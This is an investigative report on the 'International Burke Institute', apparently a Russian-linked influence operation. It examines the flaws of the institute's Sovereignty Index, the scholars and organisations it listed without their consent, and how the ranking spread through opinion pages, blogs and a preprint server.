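Each dimension also has the same maximum score, so museums and heritage sites can count for as much as an army. The United States leads China by 1.8 points. Counting political sovereignty double would put China ahead by 739.9 points to 738.7, while counting technological sovereignty double would widen the American lead to 5.6 points.

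### How 3.6 points erase the American lead

Avraham wrote that the 1.8-point gap "should fundamentally reshape the debate in Washington". But if experts supply half of every score, a small change in their ratings could close the gap.

Take China's political score of 90.8. Avraham did not give its two halves, so suppose that the statistics came to 90.0 and the experts' average rating was 91.6:

(90.0 + 91.6) / 2 = 90.8

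Now suppose that the experts had been 3.6 points more generous:

(90.0 + 95.2) / 2 = 92.6

China's political score rises by 1.8 points, which lifts its total from 649.1 to 650.9, level with the United States. The invented halves don't affect this result, because a 3.6-point increase in the experts' half always adds 1.8 points to the score. The experts could also close the gap by rating China about half a point higher in each of the seven dimensions. If their ratings counted for only a quarter of the score, they would have to add 7.2 points in one dimension.

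The choice of raters could move the average of a 100-person panel by 3.6 points, although no single rater could. Replacing ten people who had given China 60 with ten who gave it 96 would raise the average by that much.

Honest disagreement among the experts would also make the gap uncertain. Suppose that 100 experts rate each dimension and that their ratings typically differ from the average by about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). The average of 100 such ratings has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 10/√100 = 1 point. Halving it gives 0.5 for a dimension score, and combining seven independent dimensions gives 0.5 × √7, or about 1.3, for a country's total. For the difference between two countries, the error is 1.3 × √2, or about 1.9. The reported gap of 1.8 is therefore no larger than the typical chance error. The real error could be smaller if the same people rated both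 countries and generous raters were generous to both, or larger, since 10 points is only an assumption.

Avraham's main point, that the two countries are nearly level, would still hold after a shift of two or three points, but not if the expert ratings had a general bias. If the experts had rated China 10 points too high in every dimension, correcting the error would lower its total by 35 points and widen the gap to 36.8 points.

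*The Sovereignty Gap* claims much less for the numbers. Its abstract describes them as "heuristic estimates", or rough guides, rather than "cardinally measured quantities". Weights in kilograms are cardinal because the difference between 60 and 61 is the same as that between 90 and 91, so people can add and subtract them. If the index's scores lack this property, a gap of 1.8 points has no definite meaning. The totals are also doubtful, because the institute added scores to get them.

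### What an outsider would need to check a score

An outsider could check the statistical half of a dimension score by looking up the original figures and converting them to the scale of 0 to 100 again. Subtracting the result from twice the dimension score would then give the experts' half, but this would not show that any expert had given that rating.

Someone who wanted a particular result could even work backwards from it. To turn a statistical score of 92.0 into a final score of 95.4, they would need an expert average of 98.8, which they could invent. Nobody has shown that the institute did this, but outsiders couldn't tell an invented average from a real one without the individual ratings and some proof that real people had given them.

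Accounts of the panel's size also differ. Avraham's article about the United States and China mentions more than 100 specialists from over 50 countries "per component". Avraham's *When Small Countries Take Technical Sovereignty into Their Own Hands*, published on Foreign Policy Blogs, refers to "hundreds of specialists worldwide". According to Šlerka, the institute claims more than 100 experts from 50 countries for the whole index.

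This would have been a lot of work even for 100 people. If each of them had rated 200 countries in seven dimensions, they would have produced 140,000 ratings, or 1,400 each. If they had divided up the countries, far fewer than 100 people would have rated each one. And if the experts had rated only their own countries, roughly 150 countries would have had no rater.

Brandt and Šlerka reported that the institute listed experts without their knowledge, which is another reason for doubt. This does not prove that the panel was invented, because the experts on the website and the raters of the index may be different people. But a list of the raters' names would not settle the matter until somebody had contacted them.

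Raters can have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they live under a government they are assessing. The compilers can still publish every rating under a code number and explain how they recruited the raters. Outsiders could then see how widely the ratings differed and whether removing a few raters would change the ranking. Avraham wrote that the institute makes its full methodology available, but outsiders would need the ratings themselves to make these checks. *The Sovereignty Gap* describes its pilot scores in the abstract as "illustrative rather than externally replicated".

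The *Sovereignty Index* from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, covers much the same subject and is easier to check. It compares the 27 EU members in six fields: climate, defence, economy, health, migration and technology. ECFR's list of indicators gives sources and dates. The figures for long-term bond yields, for example, came from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and referred to March 2022. Other parts of the index, such as the strength of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese lobbies in each country, depend more on judgement.

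ECFR also has a political aim. It says openly that it wants the EU to build European sovereignty, and it scores countries by what they contribute to that. Readers who disagree with that aim can discount the ranking or recalculate parts of it.

Compilers can also choose not to produce a single number. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (Skaaning and Hudson, 2026) describes a set of measures published online by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The measures use 155 indicators from various scholars and organisations, including expert surveys, and cover 174 countries from 1975 to 2025. International IDEA does not combine them into one index of democracy, so a high score on one aspect can't hide a low score on another.

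### Russia's place above Europe

OpenAI wrote that the index portrayed Russia favourably and that its promoters used it to denigrate Western countries. The Jerusalem Post reported that the index also appeared designed to praise Russia's allies. However, a text on the institute's website credits the United States with "the No. 1 sovereignty index in the world", which seems unusual for Russian propaganda.

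The next three countries, China, Switzerland and Russia, belong to neither NATO nor the EU, which resolves much of the contradiction. Russia, in fourth place, ranks above every EU member and every NATO member except the United States.

OpenAI, Meta and Šlerka do not give Russia's score, or any scores or ranks for France, Germany and Ukraine. Those three are almost certainly among the nearly 200 countries in the index. If so, they rank fifth or lower, but how far they trail Russia in points is unknown.

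The index ranks the United States first, which also suits the argument it was used to support. According to Meta, the operation used the index to back the claim that certain countries were losing sovereignty to the United States and to institutions such as NATO and the EU. A low ranking for the United States would have made it harder to present Germany as an American dependency.

Russia's nuclear weapons, energy and food exports, and domestic search engines and social networks are reasons to rank it high. But judged by whether it can replace its suppliers, Russia should have lost points under sanctions, because it now depends heavily on China for electronics and machinery that it used to buy from many countries. Without Russia's seven scores, nobody can tell how the institute weighed these strengths against that dependence.

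The scores that Avraham did publish suggest that the method favours centralised states. China beats the United States on political sovereignty, which Avraham attributed to "centralized decision-making and high institutional cohesion". China's informational score benefits from an internet closed to Western platforms. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Greece vs. England* (2026) gives Britain about 77 for political sovereignty, almost 14 points less than China, even though Britain has left the EU. Avraham still called that score strong.

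The International Business Times contributor wrote that the index does not measure how democratic a country is or whether its policies are right. That is reasonable in principle, because a dictatorship can be more independent than a democracy. But Avraham counted China's open political conflict with the United States and its tight central control as points in its favour. By that reasoning, a government would gain points for concentrating power and shutting out foreign websites, as the Russian government has done.

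This slant could come from a sincere but questionable idea of sovereignty. The published numbers are not enough to determine whether somebody also adjusted individual scores in favor of Russia or against its critics.

### The texts on France, Germany, the United States and the EU

The institute's commentary was much more openly partisan. OpenAI found that the institute's reports on individual countries focused especially on critics of Russia's war on Ukraine, such as France and Germany. It described the reports as typically critical and sometimes polemical. That choice of countries would favour Russia even if every report were accurate. OpenAI quoted four examples but did not say how it chose them, so they may be harsher than the rest.

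The text on France blamed President Emmanuel Macron for selling off the country. It claimed that "France was opened like a safe with historical capital" and described Macron as a manager from the Rothschild bank, where he did work before entering politics. The Rothschild name often appears in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which makes the phrase a strange choice for an institute that presented itself as Israeli.

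The German text combined demands that many German voters would share, such as an industrial policy that protects jobs, with a call for "real military sovereignty, not dependence on American bases". It contrasted loyalty to the German people with loyalty to "corporate boards of directors in New York". A reader who agreed about jobs could come to accept the position on bases, which matters far more to Moscow.

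In the American text, the writer claimed that President Donald Trump had arrived in Beijing at the top of the ranking and left after steps that amounted to "a voluntary reduction in autonomy". The index could hardly have shown this, since a visit does not change a country's literacy rate or its stock of warheads. OpenAI's excerpt also includes no score from after the trip. The writer used the ranking to lend weight to a political opinion about one meeting.

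OpenAI's example on the EU is a comparison of Slovakia and Italy whose title calls them "Hostage-Countries" of the union. Both countries joined voluntarily, and any member may leave, as Britain did.

The four passages disparage Russia's opponents without mentioning Russia, leaving readers to draw the comparison. The main evidence that the index flattered Russia is therefore the country's fourth-place ranking, whereas the texts are the main evidence that the institute disparaged the West.

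A ranking for one period also cannot show that a country is losing sovereignty. That would take scores from at least two dates, calculated in the same way, as International IDEA provides for democracy. Separate evidence would then be needed that the lost power had gone to Washington, NATO or the EU rather than disappearing in, say, a recession.

### A milder version of the argument

Avraham's articles are calmer than the passages OpenAI quoted, and some of their points are familiar from mainstream economics. *Greece vs. England* points out that Greece gave up control of its currency when it adopted the euro, so it could not devalue when its debt crisis came. Its economy shrank by 26% between 2008 and 2014. In July 2015, 61.31% of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms, and within days the government accepted stricter ones. Greece is a clear example of how membership of a currency union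 can limit a government.

The article also describes the costs of leaving the EU and concludes that neither Greece nor Britain is fully independent, so it is more balanced than crude propaganda. But it gives only one score from the index, 77 for Britain, and none for Greece. Its argument would work just as well without the index. Mentioning the index in every other paragraph mainly made it look like an established analytical tool.

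On NATO, Avraham contrasted Lithuania, which imports about 85% of its military equipment, with Türkiye, which makes roughly 70% of its own. The figures point to a difference in autonomy, but their meaning for sovereignty depends on whether an alliance reduces a small state's independence or protects it. Lithuania has fewer than three million people and a border with Russia, and could not build a modern air force by itself. It joined NATO so that it would not have to face Russia alone, and a score that counts only its imports leaves out that protection.

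The article on small countries applied similar reasoning to the EU. Avraham wrote that Montenegro, which hopes to join, had gained stability by adopting European digital rules but had limited its freedom to decide. Avraham described Albania as the bolder alternative, a "laboratory state" free to set its own data protection standards. The article gave no index score for either country and did not mention that Albania is also an EU candidate, so it must align its laws with the same European rules.

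## Scholars and organisations listed without their knowledge

Besides the index, the institute had lists of experts and partner organisations. Šlerka reported hundreds of experts, while The Jerusalem Post reported dozens. A listing is false if the person or organisation never agreed to it, and the best evidence of that is usually their denial.

### Scholars who denied any connection

Susan Ariel Aaronson, the George Washington University professor whose article the institute had reposted, did not know about the listing until Quiroz-Gutierrez asked about it. Aaronson said she was not associated with the institute in any way.

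The list included at least three Council on Foreign Relations experts, who had not heard of the institute either. Brandt did not name them, so outsiders cannot ask them directly, but the Council was well placed to do so.

Radim Polčák, a vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, also learned of the listing from a journalist. He told Šlerka's newsroom that he had "no idea what this is about". In early October, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the institute still had a page for him in the "experts" section of its website.

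At least five living scholars, then, had nothing to do with the institute. If half of the listed experts had agreed to be there, the chance that five picked at random would all deny it would be 1 in 32 (0.5⁵). The journalists did not pick at random, but a Czech outlet would naturally look for a Czech professor and the Council for its own staff, which has little to do with whether a person had agreed. However, the three Council experts are a weaker sample than three unrelated people, because somebody may have copied their names from the same staff page.

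False listings were therefore probably common, but five cases are too few to estimate how common. At least one of the experts was willing, since Avraham openly wrote as an expert of the institute.

### The dead and the silent

Quiroz-Gutierrez also found that the institute listed two experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, who had died before it existed. Avineri was an Israeli political scientist, and Jiang was presumably the Chinese legal scholar of that name. Both died in 2023, more than a year before anyone registered the institute's website.

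The institute called itself an "expert community" and, in the description that The Jerusalem Post published, said that it "brings together researchers, experts, journalists, and authors". A reader would take that to mean people who had joined. The institute could reply that these were author pages for its open-access library, and that a library can hold an author's work without the author being affiliated with it. That would be a fair answer if the institute had labelled the pages as a catalogue.

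There is no such denial from Francis Fukuyama or Noam Chomsky. OpenAI reported only that the institute claimed them as experts on 17 July 2026. Neither had replied to Quiroz-Gutierrez when Fortune published its article on 27 August, and Šlerka wrote on 7 October that neither had officially commented.

The institute probably listed these two without asking as well, given the other denials. They were its most famous names, and a new think tank that had recruited them would have had good reason to feature them at an event or in an interview. But well-known people leave many press enquiries unanswered, so their silence is not evidence either way. The listings remain unconfirmed, but not proven false, until one of them comments or the institute produces an agreement.

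Yunas Samad's article about Pakistan appeared under the name of a University of Nottingham professor. OpenAI took its sample from articles linked to the institute's experts, so the professor presumably had a page there. OpenAI showed that the credit was wrong but did not report whether the professor knew about it.

### Kate Howell and Kate Hooper

Kate Howell is a professor of food science at the University of Melbourne. The institute had a page with her name and portrait that falsely presented her as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank. The page also falsely credited her with the copied study of migration governance.

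OpenAI found that the portrait on the page was identical to one on a 2017 web page that introduced Howell as a speaker, and that the study came from the Migration Policy Institute. The study's real authors were Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper.

OpenAI thought that false credits like this one suggested a wish to hide where the articles came from. But this page named the real publisher, the Migration Policy Institute, as Howell's employer, so anyone who looked for the article on that organisation's website could have found the original with its three authors.

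A mix-up seems more likely. Hooper is a senior policy analyst at the Migration Policy Institute, and the two women's names are very similar. Whoever made the page had the right article, employer and first name, but the wrong surname and photo. Nobody seems to have noticed that the woman listed as a migration expert worked on food. A person in a hurry could have confused the two women, as could a program searching the web for a matching portrait.

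A mix-up would mean the institute did not choose Howell on purpose, but it would not excuse listing people without asking. If the institute had written to Hooper for permission, Hooper would probably have supplied the correct name and a photograph.

Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, someone changed the credit to Hooper. The institute was evidently following the coverage and could correct a page quickly. The new credit was closer to the truth, but it is not known whether Hooper had agreed to appear on the site. Hooper did not immediately answer Quiroz-Gutierrez's request for comment.

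### UNICEF and the other supposed partners

The institute also named UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Brandt reported the denial about a week after OpenAI's announcement and noted that the website still listed the agency and that the institute's angry statement about Le Monde's article did not address the claimed partnership. By then the institute had corrected the credit on the migration study.

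In October, the Russian investigative outlet The Insider contacted several of the supposed partners. *Kremlin-linked Israeli "think tank" turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026), its article, reports that the institute had also listed the United Nations, its cultural agency UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies armed conflict and military spending. All of them, along with UNICEF, said they had never worked with the Burke Institute.

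The Insider misreports OpenAI's findings when it writes that the operators used ChatGPT to create the material that the institute published. OpenAI had ruled out its models as the source of the website's articles. The mistake does not affect the denials, because The Insider got them from the organisations themselves.

The supposed partners all publish statistics that people use to compare countries, which may explain why the institute chose them. Avraham named the United Nations and the World Bank as sources for the index, and somebody at the institute may have turned a list of data sources into a list of partners. Even if this was an honest error, it would be a serious one, because a partnership requires both sides to agree, whereas anyone can download the World Bank's figures without the bank knowing.

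In a statement that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, the institute defended itself by arguing that other people's use of its name or publications was not in itself evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". By the same reasoning, the institute's use of UNICEF's name was not in itself evidence that UNICEF cooperated with it.

The old lists have since become harder to check. Within hours of The Insider publishing an investigation on 22 October, somebody turned the institute's website into a parody that advertised boxer shorts. The Insider did not identify who did it. Readers may now need archived copies or the screenshots in OpenAI's report to see what the institute used to claim.

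### How a borrowed reputation persuades

A journalist who comes across the index and wants to know whether the institute is serious might pick Aaronson from its list of experts and search for the name. The university's website would confirm that Aaronson is a professor of international affairs. The article on the institute's page is competent, because Aaronson wrote it. A five-minute check would therefore turn up only true information.

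The search confirms that the expert exists, but not that the expert is connected to the institute. The university's website probably wouldn't mention the institute even if the connection were real, since academics often leave minor affiliations off their profiles. A reader would have had to ask Aaronson to be sure, and few people contact a professor before quoting a ranking.

Professors have no reason to look for these listings. Scholars who search for their own names find dozens of conference pages, library catalogues and reposted articles, so one more copy of a genuine article does not stand out. People in Howell's position are even less likely to find out, because they would not expect to be credited with an article on migration governance that they did not write. Aaronson and Polčák both learned of their listings from reporters.

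A long list also discourages checking. Somebody can add a name and a portrait in a few minutes, but a reporter has to find each person's address, write to them and wait for an answer. Checking 200 experts at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. Most readers will assume that such a long list must be mostly right, or that somebody would have complained by now. Some of the people listed may also have agreed to be on it, and a reader who happened to contact one of them would get an honest confirmation and might then trust the rest.

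Listing partner organisations also makes the institute look credible, because readers assume that a body like UNICEF investigates an institute before agreeing to work with it. The listing therefore suggests that an organisation with more time and money has already checked the institute.

*Identifying fake experts*, a study of how misinformation uses expertise, supports the idea that names are only part of the effect. It found that content and context did more than credentials alone to shape what passed for expertise. One method it describes is "epistemic trespassing", in which people make judgements outside their field. Howell's page looked like an example because it presented a food scientist explaining migration policy, but Howell had not written any of it.

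The study recommends checking both the person and the content, and the institute's pages show why both are needed. Searching for Howell would have exposed the migration article immediately, but to expose Samad's article a reader would have had to search for a sentence from the text, because searching for the Nottingham professor would not have revealed it.

Others have used scholars' names in similar ways without any known political purpose. Seher Asaf (2026) reported in *"AI Slop" Papers Published Under Prominent Academics' Names* that a group of little-known journals had published low-quality AI-generated papers under the names of professors who had not written them. One worry was that doctoral students would see the famous names and submit their own work there. The institute's material was usually better, since most of the articles in OpenAI's sample were copies of texts that other people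 had already edited and published. Even a suspicious reader would find less wrong with these than with a bad paper.

### What the listed scholars said and could do

Aaronson, who helps lead a US government-funded research institute on trustworthy AI, called the situation "really disturbing". She was mainly concerned about trust, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI governance depends on it and that cases like this one damage it. She also complained that there was little federal regulation to deal with such cases and that the Trump administration was governing AI opaquely.

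Stricter AI rules might have made it harder for the operators to promote the institute, but they would hardly have kept Aaronson's name off its website, since anyone can copy a professor's name and article by hand. Laws on privacy, copyright and the misuse of a person's name address this more directly.

The harm to each scholar is hard to measure. Aaronson did not mention a lost job or a damaged friendship, and most visitors to the site probably never opened her page. But a colleague who did could have concluded she had joined an institute that flattered Russia.

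Neither Aaronson nor Polčák mentioned a lawsuit or a formal complaint in their published remarks. Copyright holders can ask a website's host to remove a copied article, but this does not help people whose names appear without any of their writing. Polčák might be able to use European data protection law, which gives people the right to have false information about them corrected, but he would need someone to send the demand to.

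The institute's website named no director, so for months a lawyer would have had nobody to write to. In October, VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026) identified a "Burke International Institute" that a founder had registered in Israel in July 2025, which would give a lawyer at least a name to address.

Jenny Berrio, a scientist who reviews and combines medical and other research, faced the same problem with Research Gold, a company that sold help with such reviews. 404 Media found Berrio's name, photograph and biography on the company's website, among specialists with real careers and seemingly real portraits. Another part of the site showed people with clearly AI-generated portraits. Berrio had never agreed to be listed and found out from the reporter. Berrio then began to document what the company had done, a sensible first step because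 a website's owner can delete a page as soon as somebody complains.

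## How the index reached opinion pages and a preprint server

The scholars whose names the institute used had not agreed to help it, but at least one writer openly promoted its index in publications the institute did not own. Between late 2025 and September 2026, the index appeared in an opinion article, a newspaper reprint, a series of blog posts, an academic paper and a contributor's article on a business news site. OpenAI did not name any of these outlets in its announcement or report that the operators wrote or promoted the pieces.

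### An opinion article and its reprint

JNS, a news agency that supplies articles to Jewish newspapers, published *Behind the Rhetoric of Sovereignty*, which Avraham wrote as an expert of the institute. The article must date from late 2025, because Avraham promised in it that the institute would present scores for every United Nations member "this December".

Avraham argued that states are legally equal but differ greatly in how well they withstand sanctions, currency crises and energy cut-offs. He said the index would show governments their weak points. The article gave no country's scores or results, so readers had nothing specific to dispute. Avraham also claimed to "work with governments" on these problems but named none.

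Avraham's link to the institute appeared in the article's second paragraph, so readers who got that far could recognise the article as promotion by an insider. The author's note described Avraham as a journalist and the head of the Dona Gracia Center for Diplomacy, but did not mention the institute.

The Jewish Exponent, a Philadelphia newspaper, reprinted the article with a different note, saying that Avraham worked for the English-language website of Israel's Channel 2 News. Channel 2 went off the air in 2017, so the newspaper had probably reused an old note. This small slip suggests that nobody at the Exponent looked closely at who the author was by then. Newspapers that take articles from an agency generally rely on the agency's editing.

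Opinion pages depend on outside contributors, and their editors mostly check whether a piece is topical, readable and written by the person who signed it. They may verify a few facts but rarely audit a data set the writer mentions. An editor who looked up Avraham would have found a real journalist with a book and years of published work. The Iranian operators in the Bogus Bylines case got editors to accept articles by invented journalists, so a real journalist should have had little trouble placing articles.

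Nobody had publicly accused the institute of anything in late 2025, and an editor could hardly have known what OpenAI would report the following August. But by 17 November 2026, 12 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, JNS had not added a correction or an editor's note. None of the other outlets is known to have corrected or withdrawn its piece.

Avraham's byline shows an association with the institute, but not that Avraham knew of the operators in Russia or that they had any part in the article. A new think tank can recruit a journalist without revealing who is behind it. People in Israel may have represented the institute "in article submissions and at conferences", but OpenAI did not name them and could not determine their relationship to the operators.

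### Eight posts on Foreign Policy Blogs

The index appeared most often on Foreign Policy Blogs, a website not connected to the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The earliest known post argued that Cyprus does better than much richer oil monarchies on cognitive sovereignty. The site lists it directly after a post about a demonstration on 23 November 2025, so it probably dates from late November or early December.

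Foreign Policy Blogs published *The Unexpected Winner*, which ranked Belize above Mongolia for economic sovereignty, on 13 December 2025. The writer spoke "as an expert of the International Burke Institute", the same words Avraham used at JNS. Ten days later, Avraham wrote in *Syria and the Collapse of Sovereignty*, also on Foreign Policy Blogs, that the index ranked Syria near the bottom worldwide.

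All three posts relied on a ranking that readers could not yet consult in full. As late as 23 December, Avraham wrote that the institute was preparing to release the complete index "later this year". The Syria post contained no scores. It mentioned foreign forces in Syria without naming any of the countries involved, including Türkiye, the United States and Russia, which had fought for years on the side of the former government.

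Four more posts under Avraham's name followed in 2026: the comparison of Albania and Montenegro on 26 January, one about Hungary on 16 March, the one on Greece and Britain on 20 March, and the one on the United States and China on 21 March. The Syria post had disclosed an affiliation with the institute, but these four did not. Someone who read only the March articles would have thought an independent journalist was using an outside index. The omission may have been careless, since the earlier disclosure was still on the same website. It mattered most in the article about the United States, which urged Washington to adopt a measure of this kind.

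The most political post, Foreign Policy Blogs' *Civil Society as Controllable Chaos* (2026), discussed a speech that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had given eight weeks before the parliamentary election of 12 April. Orbán presented the European Union, not Russia, as the main threat to Hungary, and promised a "cleanup" of organisations and journalists that he accused of serving Brussels. Avraham concluded that this view of the threat "corresponds closely" to the weaknesses the index had found.

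The scores in the article do not support that conclusion well. Hungary's lowest were for military sovereignty (52.0) and technological sovereignty (52.6), and Avraham observed that Orbán had not talked about either. Hungary scored higher on economic sovereignty (64.5) and political sovereignty (66.9), the two dimensions most relevant to the dispute with Brussels. The EU had frozen billions of euros in funds for Hungary, but showing that did not require an index.

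Avraham set out the opposing view, that the EU was defending the rule of law, and wrote that the index could not settle the matter. Meta removed a separate Russian network that tried to discredit Orbán's main rivals, the Tisza party, before the same election, but did not connect that network with the institute. Orbán's argument was central to a national campaign, so a sympathetic article about it is not evidence of coordination.

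The latest known post in the series, Foreign Policy Blogs' *Delegated Sovereignty vs Absolute Control* (6 May 2026), instead favoured an EU member. It gave Portugal 472.4 points and Argentina 428.7, and attributed the difference largely to Portugal's membership of the EU and the euro. According to the post, "Portugal relinquished control and gained stability, institutional trust, and fiscal credibility." The institute's own website, by contrast, called Slovakia and Italy "Hostage-Countries" of the EU. Sometimes favouring an EU member makes the ranking look more impartial. That could have been the purpose, but whoever wrote the post may simply have been free to decide what to argue.

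Foreign Policy Blogs did not consistently take Russia's side. In 2025 it also ran posts with titles such as "Moscow's Last Bastion in the South Caucasus Crumbles". It filed the pieces about the index under "Uncategorized", where eight of the 14 entries from the Cyprus post to the Portugal post were about the index. A visitor to that page could easily have thought the index was a standard tool in foreign policy writing.

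### The paper on the political scientists' server

On 15 May 2026, nine days after the Portugal post, *The Sovereignty Gap* appeared on APSA Preprints, a preprint server of the American Political Science Association (APSA). A 2025 advertisement in *Perspectives on Politics*, one of the association's journals, described the server as a free "prepublication platform for early research outputs".

Researchers use preprint servers because peer review can take a year or more. They post a draft, other specialists comment, and the authors can revise the text before or while a journal considers it. Servers have different rules, but their checks before posting are usually light because a full review would take too long. Someone checks that the text resembles research, belongs to the field and is free of obvious plagiarism or abuse, but nobody recalculates the results.

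A notice above the abstract on the APSA server states that the paper "has not been peer-reviewed at the time of posting", and readers can post comments underneath without prior moderation. Someone who sees the paper cited elsewhere may not see the notice. An article that called it "a paper published by the American Political Science Association" would mislead readers about the association's role, even though the paper is on its server.

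The abstract resembles Avraham's article of 21 March, published eight weeks earlier on Foreign Policy Blogs. The article reads, "Traditional metrics—GDP, defense budgets, force size—capture scale, but not autonomy." The abstract reads, "Traditional metrics—GDP, defense expenditure, alliance membership—fail to capture", and goes on to the many sides of sovereignty. Both texts compare the United States with China and discuss America's regional partners and how NATO members share the cost of defence. Both warn that military strength cannot make up for weak education, dependence on foreign suppliers and political division.

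Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not show that Avraham wrote the paper. Whoever wrote it may have read the article, or both texts may draw on a description that the institute gave to people writing about the index. Organisations often hand out such material, and writers often stay close to it.

### Meta's finding on fabricated papers

Meta reported that the operators had placed fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on genuine platforms for academic research. It saw this as an attempt to "launder their narratives into the legitimate academic realm". Meta did not give the number of papers, their titles, the authors' names or the platforms, or say whether the papers were about the index.

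Brandt repeated the finding in a slightly weaker form, writing that the operators "attempted to seed" such papers. Meta wrote that the operators tried to gain academic standing by placing the papers. This implies that at least some of the papers went online, but not that any scholar took them seriously.

*The Sovereignty Gap*, a paper about the institute's index, was posted on a genuine academic server three months before Meta's report. Meta, OpenAI and Brandt do not mention it, and it fits Meta's description only if its authors are invented. A real person who believed in the index could have written the paper and posted it honestly. To find out whether the authors are real, somebody would have to trace them through a university page, earlier publications or a colleague who has met them.

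"Research hosting platforms" is also a broad term. It covers both preprint servers run by learned societies and open repositories such as Zenodo, where anyone with an account can upload a file and receive a permanent identifier. Scholarly search engines may then list the file alongside journal articles. Someone posting as an invented researcher needs an email address and a plausible manuscript, and language models have made the manuscript much easier to produce.

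The method was the reverse of the one on the institute's website, which put real scholars' names beside texts that real people had written. Meta did not explain the difference, but there are practical reasons for it. Many scholars follow their own listings in academic databases, so they would soon notice a false paper under their names. Using an invented author avoids that risk. A copied article might also fail a server's plagiarism check, which a newly written one would pass.

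### An article after the exposure

When International Business Times published *The Burke Index* on 14 September 2026, an editor who searched for the institute's name would have immediately found OpenAI's and Meta's accusations. The article claimed less than Avraham's March article, describing the index as "an attempt" to measure autonomy.

The site labelled the piece "Contributor Content" and named Matthew Edwards as its creator. Its illustration was AI-generated. As with Avraham, the byline is not evidence that Edwards knew about the operators, and unlike Avraham's early articles, the piece has no stated link to the institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted the institute's defence that other people's use of its publications does not prove cooperation. That defence is fair in Edwards's case, since his only known connection is one article.

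It is unknown whether anybody paid for the piece. The heading does not label it as sponsored, but "contributor" can mean an unpaid enthusiast, a public relations agency or a paying client. The page's code instructs Google to leave the article out of Google News but not out of ordinary search results. Publishers often do this with advertising and other material their newsrooms did not produce, so the instruction does not indicate whether this article was paid for.

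Paid placement is common. A client or an agency supplies a finished article, and a website publishes it for a fee. The client gets a link that may improve its search ranking, and it can show people that the article appeared in a familiar publication. Well-run sites label such articles clearly, but the labels tend to disappear when someone shares a link or quotes a sentence.

Meta described how another Russian network used this market. People working for ANO Dialog, the state-linked organisation behind the Armenian persona "Ani", placed favourable coverage of Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on what Meta called "pay-to-play" news sites. One article ran on a site named Wall Street Publication, and the network then bought advertisements for the article while surveying Americans on whether they viewed Dmitriev positively. Nothing similar has emerged about the International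 Business Times article.

### Twelve publications, one ranking

The 12 known pieces, counting the reprint, appeared in five outlets, and at least seven have Avraham's byline. A reporter or student who looked up the index in the summer of 2026, before the exposure, would have been reassured to see results from a news agency, a city newspaper, a foreign affairs site and a political science server. Each result makes the next one easier to believe, because readers assume that someone at the earlier outlet looked into the ranking.

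In its article on Hungary, Foreign Policy Blogs said that experts at Dor Moriah, another think tank, had referred to the index in "related analytical discussions". It did not name the experts or say what they had concluded, but readers would still have come away thinking that a second organisation had examined the figures.

Acceptance by several outlets is stronger evidence of a ranking's quality if their editors examined it independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an editor who examined a worthless ranking would accept it three times in ten. If five editors each examined it separately, all five would accept it only about once in 400 times (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). If four of them trusted the first editor's judgement instead, all five would accept it three times in ten, and a reader would see the same five outlets in both cases.

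The index may not have been examined even once. The JNS editors published an opinion piece, the Exponent reprinted it, and the APSA server carried the paper with a statement that no reviewer had checked it. Readers who wanted the underlying scores had to go back to the institute. The post on Albania and Montenegro ended by directing them there for the "full methodology and comparative sovereignty rankings", and International Business Times linked to the same place eight months later.

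## Who was behind the institute

Readers who followed these links to the institute's website could not find out who ran it. There are four separate questions about who was behind the institute: where the ChatGPT users were, who ran the social media accounts, who owned and ran the institute, and whether the Russian state directed any of it. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. For example, a freelancer in Moscow could have worked for a real institute in Tel Aviv, or a Russian company could have set up a fake institute without any official knowing.

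### Where the ChatGPT users were

OpenAI wrote that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. In US intelligence reports, that phrase means a probability of 80 to 95%, but OpenAI did not say whether it uses the same scale. Elsewhere in the announcement, it referred to "ChatGPT users in Russia" without the qualification.

Only part of the evidence is public. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, but Israel also has about a million Russian speakers. Their use of VPNs suggests Russia more strongly, because people in Israel can use ChatGPT without one. The request to hide signs of Russian authorship is weaker evidence, since a Russian speaker in either country might have made it when promoting an Israeli institute. Together these facts make Russia more likely than Israel, but they hardly justify "very likely".

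The rest of the evidence must come from account data, which OpenAI has not published. Investigators can sometimes locate a VPN user who connects once without the VPN or signs up with a Russian phone number. The users' working hours would have helped little, because Moscow and Tel Aviv are on the same time in summer.

### Who ran the social media accounts

Meta investigated the accounts on Facebook and Instagram and found "links to actors in Russia". Meta has no records for Substack and LinkedIn, so the evidence there is that OpenAI found text the operators had generated with ChatGPT in the published posts. This shows who wrote the posts, but someone in Israel could also have had the passwords to the institute's own accounts.

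The advertising payments in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales are weak evidence against a Russian origin. Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad in 2022, so a buyer there would have needed a foreign card or a go-between. Nobody has explained the payments in quetzales, but the operators may have rented or bought somebody else's advertising account, as Meta suspected in another case, where some of the fake profiles seemed to come from "account farms".

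Meta named no company, agency or person behind the institute's network, though it was more specific about other Russian networks in the same report. It attributed one to the state-linked organisation ANO Dialog and a named public relations firm. It tied another to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. It traced a third to individuals, some of whom had previously been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that closed in 2023.

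That omission is some evidence that the SDA was not behind the institute. Meta has tracked the SDA since 2022 as the company behind Doppelganger, a long-running campaign known for imitating Western news websites. Meta's investigators would probably have recognised the agency's usual accounts and servers, but they might not have recognised a new subcontractor. In a case involving France and several African countries, Meta found foreign freelancers who were probably working for Russians to hide where the network came from.

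### Who owned and ran the institute

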